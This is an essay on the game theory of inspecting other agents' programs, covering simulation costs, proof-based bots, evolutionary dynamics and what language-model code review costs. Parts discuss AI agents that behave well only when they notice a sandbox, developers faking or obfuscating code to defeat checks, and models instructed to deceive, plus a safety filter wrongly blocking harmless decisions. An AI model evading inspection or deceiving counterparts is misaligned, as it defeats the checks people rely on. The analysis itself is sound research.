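Economists found a similar problem in games where one player moves first and the other can pay to see the move. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, showed that any observation cost, however small, eliminates the first mover's entire advantage in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games a small observation cost gives players the same payoffs as if the move could not be seen. The advantage returned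 when they assumed players are not perfectly rational.

In the trust game, a few imperfect clients could also help. When every client walks out, Bobble earns nothing whether its assistant is honest or not, so a small number of exceptions can decide which is better. Suppose some clients simulate and a few others trust blindly. An honest assistant earns $25,000 from each client who stays, while a dishonest one earns $150,000 from each blind truster and nothing from the rest. Honesty is better for Bobble if more than five in six of these clients simulate. If fewer do, dishonesty is better, and the other clients are right to stay away.

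Paying Alice to simulate would also remove the bad equilibrium. If the simulation cost c is negative, simulating is always her best move, and Bobble does best by being honest. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that this would work in practice, because a client paid to simulate has a reason to do it carelessly and keep some of the money.

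### When simulation makes things worse

Simulation helps in the trust game because Bobble's only secret is whether it will cheat. In another example by Kovařík and colleagues, two people consider founding a startup that would earn each of them 100. One would keep their profit in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess the password, but a wrong guess means prison, so they don't try and the project goes ahead.

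If the partner can cheaply simulate the person who chose the password, the partner can learn the password and steal the money. Stealing raises the partner's payoff from 100 to 200, so simulating is worthwhile at any cost below 100. The person with the password expects this and refuses to join, so both are worse off than if simulation had been impossible or very expensive.

The ability to simulate can also harm only the player who has it, even when it is free. Take a game with these payoffs, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

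| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player plays Down and gets 2. Simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the column player plays Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. In this equilibrium, the column player gets 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

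In zero-sum games, simulation can never benefit the player being simulated. In other games, an intermediate simulation cost works best. Kovařík and colleagues combine the startup game with a second game that heavily favours Bob, the player who can be simulated, and let Bob choose which to play. Without simulation, Alice expects the unfair game and walks out. With free simulation, she would steal Bob's profit in the startup game, so Bob walks out. At c = 101, simulating is not worthwhile for Alice if she only uses it to steal, but it is worthwhile as protection against the unfair game. Bob then chooses the startup game more than 99% of the time and earns about 100, while Alice simulates a quarter of the time and earns about 75. The paper also proves that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard, so there is probably no simple rule for telling these cases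 apart.

### If the check can be fooled

The model assumes that simulation is always accurate, and that the AI either can't tell it is in a simulation or can't do anything about it. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this will be harder to ensure as agents become more capable. An agent that behaves differently when tested would violate these assumptions. The company could also provide fake source code, or change the code after the client has looked at it.

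A small extension of the trust game allows for imperfect checks. Suppose a simulation catches a dishonest assistant only with probability r, because the assistant sometimes notices the sandbox and behaves well there. The cheating rate then becomes c/(rL). If the equilibrium still existed, a $7,000 check that catches half of dishonest assistants would leave a cheating rate of 14% instead of 7%.

If Alice simulates Bobble's assistant every time and catches a dishonest one with probability r, cheating still earns Bobble $150,000 × (1 − r) on average. This is more than the $25,000 from honesty unless r is at least 5/6. Below that, Bobble always cheats and Alice walks out, even if simulation is free. High stakes can make the cost of simulation trivial, but the more Bobble can steal, the more accurate the check has to be. If a theft were worth $2.5 million and an honest deal still earned Bobble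 $25,000, the check would have to catch at least 99% of cheats.

The model also lets only one side simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that can jointly simulate their own situation, including the simulations their simulated copies would run. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with later rounds discounted. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma permanent defection can be one too, so the agents may still end up in the wrong equilibrium.

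### Agents that randomise

Another assumption is that simulation reveals the agent's exact action, even if the agent chooses at random. This would be unrealistic for an agent with a source of random numbers that the client can't predict. The 2024 paper considers a weaker kind of simulation that reveals only the probability of each action. Against a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, a player with exact simulation would win every time, while a player with the weaker kind would learn only that each move has a probability of one third.

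Simulation has no benefit in the basic trust game if it shows Alice only the probabilities of what Bob's robot will do. In the paper's version, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and his robot either makes a $40,000 profit, which they split evenly, or steals the loan. Simulation costs $2,000. If Bob's robot were always honest, he could replace it with one that is honest 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend after seeing the probabilities. He could go as low as 85%, where her expected profit from lending just covers the $2,000.

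Bob can lower his honesty rate further, because once Alice has paid $2,000 for the simulation, she can't get it back. She will then lend as long as lending earns anything on average, which is true down to an honesty rate of 83.3%. At that rate, lending earns her nothing on average, so she loses the $2,000 she paid to simulate. She therefore doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks out. The same argument holds for any positive simulation cost, even one cent. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off in any game where the agent sees the client's move before choosing its own.

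It can help if Alice has a safer option. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, without the robot being able to tell. Each side then earns $10,000 if the robot is honest. If it isn't, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. Bob can no longer lower the robot's honesty rate to 83.3%, because below about 88% Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88%, full trust earns her about $5,900 on average, which can cover the cost of a simulation.

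In equilibrium, Bob usually uses the 88% robot and occasionally one that always steals. Alice either simulates the robot or partially trusts it without simulating. The share of robots that always steal equals the simulation cost divided by the $25,000 Alice would lose to one, or 8% when a simulation costs $2,000. Lowering the cost toward zero eliminates these robots, but the 88% robot remains and still cheats about 12% of the time. Even when simulation is almost free, Alice earns at most about $5,900, compared with the $20,000 she would get if Bob were always honest.

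Weaker simulation has an advantage in cases like the startup. If the password comes from a random number generator, simulating the person who set it reveals only that it is random, so the partner can't steal the money and the project can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which both sides benefit if simulation reveals only the probabilities, but not if it reveals the exact action.

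## Why a tiny cost is not the same as no cost

In the trust game, cheating falls gradually as checks get cheaper, so treating a one-cent check as free would give almost exactly the right answer, as long as the two sides do business at all.

In Garrabrant's model, by contrast, any cost at all stops two FairBots from being in equilibrium. An equilibrium of the cost-free game is a good guide to a game with small costs only if the costly games have equilibria that approach it as the cost shrinks.

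Some equilibria that exist when checking is free have no equilibrium near them when checking has a small cost. When checking is free, any mix of FairBots and PrudentBots is an equilibrium, because everybody earns 2 and neither a CooperateBot nor a DefectBot would earn more. When checking has a cost c, PrudentBots earn less than FairBots unless there are CooperateBots to cheat. For small c, the only cooperative equilibrium is then Garrabrant's mixture, in which a share c/2 of the population are PrudentBots. As c falls to zero, that mixture approaches a population of FairBots alone. An even split of FairBots and PrudentBots is therefore an equilibrium at zero cost, but there is no equilibrium near it when c is small and positive.

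A tiny inspection cost barely changes the programs' payoffs, but it changes which programs can persist.

### Machines that repeat the game

Economists ran into this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, credit Rubinstein with starting one line of work on it in 1986. In his model, each player chooses a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies the player's move and which state follows each possible move by the other player. A player's payoff depends on the moves and on how many states its machine has.

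Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that always cooperates needs only one. Both machines earn R in every round against tit-for-tat, so they tie if states are free. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, provided the game goes on long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

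If states cost anything, a player facing tit-for-tat does better with the machine that always cooperates. The other player can then switch to always defecting, which also needs only one state and earns T. The same happens without a numerical cost, as long as a player chooses the simpler of two machines that earn the same.

The extra state is there to punish defection, but two tit-for-tat machines never enter it when they play each other. Any machine with a punishment state that goes unused has the same weakness, because its owner can remove that state without losing any payoff.

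Cooperation can survive if the machines use the punishment. For example, suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and a two-state machine starts by defecting and switches to cooperating only if the other player also defects. It then cooperates until the other player defects, which sends it back to the defecting state. Two copies of this machine defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round, so their long-run average payoff is 2.

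No one-state machine does as well against it. Always cooperating earns −1 in every round, because the two-state machine never leaves its defecting state. Always defecting earns 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. The second state is therefore worth keeping if it costs less than 0.5 per round. If the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead, always defecting would also average 2, so any cost for the second state would make the one-state machine better.

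PrudentBot's second level of checking survives in Garrabrant's mixture for a similar reason, because PrudentBot keeps using it to cheat CooperateBots.

### A game with no equilibrium

Halpern and Pass extend the idea from finite automata to arbitrary programs. Each player chooses a program and receives a payoff that depends on the moves and on the program's complexity, which could mean its running time, memory use or length.

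Halpern and Pass give rock-paper-scissors as an example. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. In their version, a program that always plays the same move is charged 1 and a program that randomises is charged 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much on average as randomising and saves the extra 1, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But two fixed moves can't be an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch to a move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same argument works however small the extra charge is.

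Making small amounts of computing free doesn't always create an exact equilibrium. Suppose the first 10,000 steps cost nothing. A program that tosses fair coins for a limited time can't divide the outcomes into three equal parts, because no power of two is divisible by three. It can get extremely close, but Halpern and Pass show that there is still no exact equilibrium.

The game has an approximate equilibrium. If both players randomise equally and the extra cost is a billionth, neither can gain more than a billionth by switching. Halpern and Pass point out that a cost of switching strategies can make an approximate equilibrium exact if the switching cost exceeds the possible gain.

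This also applies to two FairBots. Replacing one with a CooperateBot saves c per meeting, but somebody has to write, test and install the replacement. If that costs $500 and each check costs a thousandth of a cent, the switch pays for itself after 50 million meetings. An owner who expects fewer meetings would lose money by switching.

Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the set of basic programs is finite. Randomising is free in Garrabrant's mixture, since each agent in the population can run one fixed program and the mixing comes from the random meetings.

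### A small cost can also protect cooperation

In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, the standard argument is that both players defect in every round. Defecting in the last round is safe because no later round is left in which to punish it. That makes defecting in the second-last round safe too, and so on back to the first.

Halpern and Pass add a charge for memory. Their tit-for-tat program needs no memory because it receives the other program's last move as an input. The best way to exploit tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but that requires counting rounds, which takes memory. If the charge exceeds the gain from one defection in the last round, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

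In their example, cheating a cooperator earns 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection −3 and being cheated −5. If each round's payoffs count for 90% as much as those of the round before, a memory charge of 0.01 supports cooperation in any game of at least 51 rounds. A smaller charge also works if the game is longer.

Halpern and Pass note that this works only if tit-for-tat has no cost. If reading the other player's last move had a cost, a program that always cooperated would get the same payoff without that cost, and the equilibrium would fail. So a tiny cost can support cooperation or undermine it, depending on whether it falls on the cheating program or the checking program.

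### Discounting payoffs by computing time

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) uses a different kind of cost. If a player's program takes t steps, its payoff is multiplied by (1 − δ)^t, where δ is a small number. If δ is one millionth, a program that takes 10,000 steps loses about 1% of its payoff.

That loss is 10 cents on a $10 deal and $100,000 on a $10 million deal, so it stays at 1% however high the stakes are. The rule fits the cost of delay when waiting reduces the value of the whole deal, but it doesn't fit an electricity bill, which is the same for both deals. Faster computers do reduce the loss. Fortnow and Santhanam make δ a million times smaller for a player whose computer is a million times faster.

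In a *uniform equilibrium*, the most that either player could gain by switching from their program to any other fixed program shrinks to zero as δ approaches zero for both players. In a *strong* uniform equilibrium, this holds even if the alternative program can depend on δ.

Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every equilibrium of an ordinary game with finitely many moves corresponds to a strong uniform equilibrium, with the same payoffs in the limit. This is compatible with the rock-paper-scissors example because the two results use different definitions of equilibrium. Halpern and Pass's exact equilibrium rules out any gain from switching, while a uniform equilibrium allows gains that disappear in the limit. Two FairBots would fail the exact definition at every positive c, because either could gain c by becoming a CooperateBot. They would meet the looser definition because that gain goes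 to zero.

The looser test is more reasonable for a person or company choosing a program once, since saving a billionth of a dollar doesn't justify rewriting software. It is less reasonable for a population in which higher earners multiply, because small gains accumulate there.

### When cheaper computing doesn't help

Some effects of computing cost remain even under the looser test. In the factoring game, Alice chooses a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If computing is free, Bob always wins.

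When payoffs are discounted for computing time, Fortnow and Santhanam find that the result depends on how hard factoring is. If a fast method for factoring exists, and Bob's discount is enough smaller than Alice's, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every uniform equilibrium. If factoring is hard for typical numbers, there is also a uniform equilibrium in which Alice wins by sending a random number and Bob gives up immediately. As the discounts shrink, Alice sends a longer number, so factoring it would still take Bob too long to be worthwhile.

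This matters for inspection because the developer of the program being inspected can often choose how hard it is to analyse. A developer with something to hide could respond to easier inspection by making its program more complicated, as Alice does. Unlike Bob, FairBot defects when its limited search fails, so a program it can't analyse earns only P against it. But FairBot will also defect against honest programs that are too complicated to check.

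Competition can also use up the entire payoff. In another of Fortnow and Santhanam's games, two players each name a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins 100. Without computing costs, there is no equilibrium, because each player can always name a larger number. With discounting, there are uniform equilibria, but in all of them both players' payoffs fall to zero as the discount per step approaches zero. This happens because the players take so many steps that even a tiny discount on each one uses up the prize.

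Fortnow had already applied this kind of discounting to Tennenholtz's program game in a 2008 technical report. Fortnow and Santhanam say he did so to obtain a wider range of program equilibria, so discounting payoffs for computing time doesn't always reduce the number of equilibria.

### How slowly a small advantage grows

These results show what players can gain by switching, but not how quickly a population would respond. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, a CooperateBot always earns exactly c more than a FairBot. The ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/c units of time, using the same unit as for Garrabrant's spiral. CooperateBots take about 6.9/c units to grow from one agent in 1,000 to half the population.

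Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents, and a check costs a tenth of a cent on deals where $10 depends on cooperation, so c is 0.0001. The company replaces each agent about once a week, and an agent that earns $10 more per deal than another gets copied 2.7 times as often, so one unit of time is about a week. If selection were the only force, CooperateBots would take about 69,000 weeks, or 1,300 years, to grow from a single agent to half the fleet.

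The company would surely change its software before then. A faster computer could also reduce c, which would slow the growth further.

### When chance matters more than the cost

In a population of 1,000 agents, both selection and chance always affect which ones are copied. A single CooperateBot may disappear because the company happens not to copy it, even if it earns slightly more than the other agents.

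The *Moran process* is a standard model of this. At each step, one agent is copied, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes a version in which the chance of being copied is proportional to e^(β × payoff). The number β, called the *intensity of selection*, measures how strongly earnings affect copying. In the example of the purchasing agents, β is 1.

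If a new program has no advantage, each of the N agents is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. The probability that the new program takes over is therefore 1/N, the benchmark that *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* uses to decide whether selection favours a newcomer. With an advantage of c, the standard formula for the probability is

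(1 − e^(−βc)) / (1 − e^(−Nβc))

For the 1,000 purchasing agents, Nβc is 0.1. The formula gives a CooperateBot a 0.105% chance of taking over a population of FairBots, compared with 0.1% if checking were free. If the company introduced 20,000 CooperateBots, one at a time, about 21 would take over with the checking cost, compared with about 20 if checking were free.

The cost starts to matter when Nβc is well above one, because the probability of a takeover is then close to βc, which is Nβc times what it would be by chance. With a million agents instead of 1,000, Nβc would be 100, and the same tiny cost would make takeovers about 100 times more likely than chance. The strength of selection matters as much as the number of agents. A company that copied only its top earners, however small their lead, would have a very large β, so a tiny cost could decide which programs survive even in a small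 fleet.

But a cost too small to matter doesn't make the population safe. If CooperateBots and FairBots tie, nothing stops CooperateBots from becoming common by chance. García and Traulsen describe the same problem in the repeated game. With no complexity cost, a population of tit-for-tat players can drift towards unconditional cooperation, and then defectors can invade.

### Cycles in small populations

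In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population with three strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which had a small complexity cost. Always defecting was the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which any player who switched strategy would do worse. But the population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. In some cases, it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

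*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) follows this set-up closely. Tit-for-tat pays c once per match for remembering the opponent's last move. With ten rounds per match and per-round payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a tit-for-tat player earns 20 − c against a cooperator or another tit-for-tat player, and 9 − c against a defector. A defector earns 10 against another defector and 12 against tit-for-tat. If c is 0.1, tit-for-tat spreads among defectors once it makes up more than 12.2% of the population. If c is zero, the threshold is still 11.1%, because tit-for-tat loses the first round to every defector.

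FairBot doesn't lose that round, because it checks before it acts. With 1,000 agents and an inspection cost c of 0.0001, each FairBot earns more than a DefectBot once there are two FairBots. A single FairBot therefore only needs to be copied once by chance for the population to escape universal defection.

The same method applies to CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. In the table, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, β = 1, and new programs arrive so rarely that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The last row for each population size shows the long-run share of time in which every agent is a DefectBot.

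| | c = 0 | c = 0.0001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 agents** | | | | |
| One CooperateBot takes over FairBots | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| One FairBot takes over DefectBots | 7.4% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Time spent in universal defection | 12% | 12% | 18% | 75% |
| **1,000 agents** | | | | |
| One CooperateBot takes over FairBots | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One FairBot takes over DefectBots | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.008% |
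| Time spent in universal defection | 4% | 4% | 34% | 99.9% |

When the checking cost c is 0.0001, the results are almost the same as when checking is free. When c is 0.1, defection dominates, especially in the larger population, because CooperateBots replace FairBots more often and FairBots rarely replace DefectBots.

When checking is free, the larger population defects less because random drift towards CooperateBots is weaker. When checking has a small cost (c = 0.01), the larger population defects more because selection acts more reliably on small payoff differences. A cost that is negligible for a fleet of 100 agents may therefore matter for a fleet of 1,000.

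These percentages depend on the choice of programs. The table omits PrudentBot, which would exploit CooperateBots before they became common. García and Traulsen criticise the model of Imhof and colleagues because two of its three strategies are cooperative, which favours cooperation when selection is weak. Two of the three programs in the table are cooperative too. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation was modestly but noticeably less common.

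The assumption that new programs arrive rarely is also strong. When a CooperateBot takes over 1,000 agents purely by chance, it takes about 1,000 rounds of replacement on average, or 19 years if the company replaces each agent weekly. If the company introduced new programs every month, several would compete at once, and its choices about which to introduce could matter more than chance or the cost of checking.

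## What inspecting a program or a language model costs

The models so far used values of c from a tenth of the stakes down to a millionth. The actual cost of a check depends on how the inspector carries it out. The inspector can run the other program, search for a proof about it, pay a language model to read it, or test it many times. These methods differ in cost and in how fast that cost rises with the stakes.

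### Running the other program

The simplest check is to run the counterpart and copy what it does. This takes a single run against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but two programs that both do this never stop running each other.

Oesterheld's solution was a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running its counterpart. Otherwise it runs its counterpart and cooperates only if the counterpart cooperated in that run. When two of these programs meet, each copy may run another, but every copy has the same chance of stopping, so the chain eventually ends. The last copy cooperates, so the copy that ran it cooperates too, and so on back to the original. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this program is easy to write. It also works on counterparts that are hard to interpret, because it needs only their output.

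Each copy leads on average to 1 − ε further copies, so the expected number of nested runs is (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = (1 − ε)/ε, or 1/ε including the original. A smaller ε requires more runs but makes the program harder to exploit, because a DefectBot gets cooperation only when the program stops immediately, which happens with probability ε.

| ε | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
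| Average number of nested runs | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Cost at one cent per run | $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.99 | $9.99 |
| How often a DefectBot succeeds | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε on average against this program, and an honest program earns 2. Cheating therefore earns more only if ε is above 1/2, and one nested run on average is enough to deter it. A smaller ε is worth the extra computation only if some counterparts cheat anyway.

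Suppose a fraction q of counterparts are DefectBots, the rest are copies of the program, and each nested run lowers the program's payoff by s. For small ε, the program loses about (1 − q)s/ε per meeting to nested runs and about qε(P − S) to being cheated. The total loss is smallest when these two losses are equal, at ε = √((1 − q)s / (q(P − S))).

For example, let a run cost a hundredth of a cent and let 1% of counterparts be cheats. If a cheat costs its victim $1, the best ε is about 0.1, and runs and cheating together cost about 0.2 cents per meeting. If a cheat costs $10,000, the best ε is about 0.001 and the total is about 20 cents. The stakes are 10,000 times higher, but the total is only 100 times higher, because it grows with the square root of the stakes. The cost-to-stakes ratio therefore falls by a factor of 100. (This assumes that all the honest programs use the same ε.)

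Some chains are much longer than the average. A program could set a time limit and defect when time runs out. One program in the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* does this after one second. If ε is 0.1 and the limit allows 20 nested runs, about 11% of chains between honest programs would exceed it. A limit of 50 runs would cut off about 0.5%.

A program can avoid nesting by running its counterpart once against CooperateBot, as TitForTatBot does. The same post describes a program that defeats this test by cooperating with CooperateBot but defecting against any program that tries to run it.

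### Simulating several players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each copy then starts 2(1 − ε) further copies on average. When ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the copies multiply. Cooper and colleagues show that the process may never end. It halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or 11% when ε is 0.1.

Running only one of the other players, chosen at random, avoids the problem. It can sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. It doesn't work in games where a program has to know who defected first, because a player that defects in the simulation may only be punishing someone else.

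Cooper and colleagues therefore designed a new kind of program that starts by drawing a random number T. If T is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates T earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game, running every player's program, including its own, in each round. It then responds to the whole history. The program controls the random numbers that each copy receives, so every copy has fewer rounds to simulate than the program that called it, and the process ends with probability 1.

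The program can still take extremely long to run. The number of calls at least doubles with each additional round, so a program that draws T = 20 makes more than a million calls. With ε = 0.1, T is 20 or more about 12% of the time. When ε is below 1/2, the number of calls grows faster with T than the probability of drawing T shrinks, so the expected running time is infinite even though every run ends.

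This result covers Cooper and colleagues' programs, with or without a shared source of random numbers, when at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2. It applies even with two players, because each program also simulates itself. It does not cover Oesterheld's original two-player program, which makes one nested run at a time and averages 1/ε runs.

Most of the million calls are duplicates. If the program stores each result and reuses it, it makes at most T distinct calls per player, or 40 in total for two players and T = 20. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is then finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, as long as each program's rule for responding to the history is fast to compute. With that much computation, the new programs can sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's, even between two players.

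### Searching for a proof

A proof search with a length limit k always ends, but trying every possible text is impractical. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols. Checking a single proof takes far less work, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Doubling a proof's length roughly doubles the work of checking it but squares the number of texts a blind search would have to try.

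Duclaux and colleagues relied on this difference. They formalised their results in roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those lines. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verified every theorem. It didn't matter that language models had written the proofs, because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it.

The same difference could shift much of the inspection cost to the counterpart, which could attach a proof that it will cooperate, so that the inspector would only have to check the proof. Programs that never inspect their counterpart would still have an advantage, because CooperateBot's proof is trivial, while a conditional cooperator has to prove something about its own checking.

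Proofs can also cover programs that randomise. If ε is 1/1,024, Oesterheld's program needs only ten random bits to decide whether to stop, and a proof can cover all 1,024 possibilities. Oesterheld notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that this makes it easy to prove how often the program defects against DefectBot. Proving that the program halts against itself is subtler.

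Programs written in ordinary programming languages are much harder to analyse. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. Analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass considers formal verification hopeless in practice when an adversary wrote the program.

### When the search finds nothing

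A proof search takes longest when it fails, because the program uses its whole search budget before giving up. FairBot therefore takes longer to inspect a DefectBot than a CooperateBot, for which it soon finds a proof of cooperation. It could save time by also searching for a proof that its counterpart will defect, and stopping as soon as either search succeeds. This works well against DefectBot, because the proof that it defects is short.

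It may not work against a program that defects because its search failed. The inspector would then have to prove that a search fails, as PrudentBot does. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can be longer than the search's limit. AntiBot searches for a proof, of length at most k, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

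AntiBot cannot find a proof that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So its search fails and it defects. Now suppose that whenever a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails, a proof of at most k symbols can show that the program makes its fallback move. Then there would be a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it, which is a contradiction. So some failures take more than k symbols to prove.

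Nobody knows how much longer these proofs have to be in general. For the related open problem that decides whether PrudentBot cooperates, logicians have only a lower limit on the proof's length. A proof that there are no contradictions of up to n symbols needs a length of at least n raised to some small positive power, which could be far less than n.

This can hurt an honest program. Duclaux and colleagues studied CupodTrollBot, a program that checks whether it faces one particular opponent and cooperates with everyone else. It always cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for that opponent fails. If the proof of that failure is too long for DupocBot's limit, DupocBot defects anyway.

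### Paying a language model to read the code

A language model can read almost any program, and it gives an answer whether or not a proof exists. Developers usually charge for using the model by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose the price is $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. These are round numbers, and prices vary widely between models.

| | Short check | Long check |
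|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 5,000 |
| Cost of reading | $0.010 | $0.40 |
| Cost of writing | $0.005 | $0.05 |
| Total | $0.015 | $0.45 |

The short check would cover a program of a few hundred lines, and the long one would cover a substantial piece of software. If the model used another 10,000 tokens to reason before answering, that would add $0.10 and raise the price of the short check almost eightfold.

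The extra writing often improves the answer. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models understand strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their SPARC test uses 239 strategies from Axelrod, a public software library. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

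The researchers gave the models each program in its original form and in two altered versions. For the masked version, they removed comments and replaced class names such as "TitForTat" with meaningless labels. For the obfuscated version, they replaced every name with a random string. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

| | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
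| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models relied mostly on the logic of the code, since removing the names lowered the best ones' accuracy by only a few percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model tested with and without it, and nearly doubled Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code. All the models did worse on strategies that randomise. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

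Running the strategies was a faster way to answer SPARC's question than reading them. The researchers got the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Reading is more useful when the inspector can't run the program or wants to know about situations that a few runs wouldn't cover.

In Glass's more recent tournament, the strategies were plain English texts of at most 1,000 tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each of nine strategies would do against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. If each decision took 2,500 input tokens and 20 output tokens, it would cost about half a cent, and all 81 would cost about 42 cents.

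In this game, the model's reading determines what the strategy does, so there is no separate right answer and agreement does not measure accuracy. The disagreements were all in borderline cases, such as whether a particular strategy counted as reciprocal. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also blocked eight of the decisions because they misclassified a harmless strategy as a cybersecurity risk, and an older model made those decisions instead.

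### What a misreading costs

The token price leaves out the cost of mistakes. Take the earlier example of a stranger who is a DefectBot with probability q and a FairBot otherwise. Suppose the reader judges either kind correctly with probability a, and a FairBot that the reader misjudges anticipates the inspector's defection and defects too. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, inspecting earns:

- 2 − q − c on average with a perfect reader
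- 2 − q − c − (1 − a) on average with an imperfect one

An inspection with accuracy a has an error rate of 1 − a, which adds to its cost. Even if the tokens are free, inspecting with 88% accuracy is the best option only when the chance of meeting a DefectBot is between 12% and 88%.

The cost of errors rises in proportion to the stakes, while the token price stays the same. If the payoff differences are $10, a 12% error rate costs $1.20 per meeting, or 80 times the price of the short check. If they are $10,000, it costs $1,200, while the short check still costs 1.5 cents. The 12% is only a rough guide, because SPARC did not test whether a program would cooperate with the reader.

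Paying for more readings can help. If three readings are each 88% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right 96% of the time, at a cost of 4.5 cents. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a program that is hard for one model to follow is likely to be hard for the others too.

The inspected program also bears some of the inspection cost. In Glass's game, a player loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with another player. An honest agent therefore has good reason to make its strategy easy to read.

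### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play against each other by writing programs. All the players were Kimi K2, but with different instructions. Some were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both models saw their opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. They then wrote a new strategy in words and turned it into Python code, and the two programs played ten rounds. The researchers repeated every match ten times. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains a point for a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of that colour.

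The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the models kept responding to what they had seen. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of programs from later stages as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. After the first stage, the models did most of the reading, once per stage, instead of the programs, which would have done it in every game.

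If a model's reading costs 1.5 cents, the cost per round is 0.15 cents when its new program plays ten rounds and 0.0015 cents when it plays a thousand. But saving money can't explain the change in this experiment, because the payoffs didn't include any charge for reading.

The game also affected how hard the programs were to inspect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game they became more complex for most of the match, because they had to plan movements and anticipate the opponent's.

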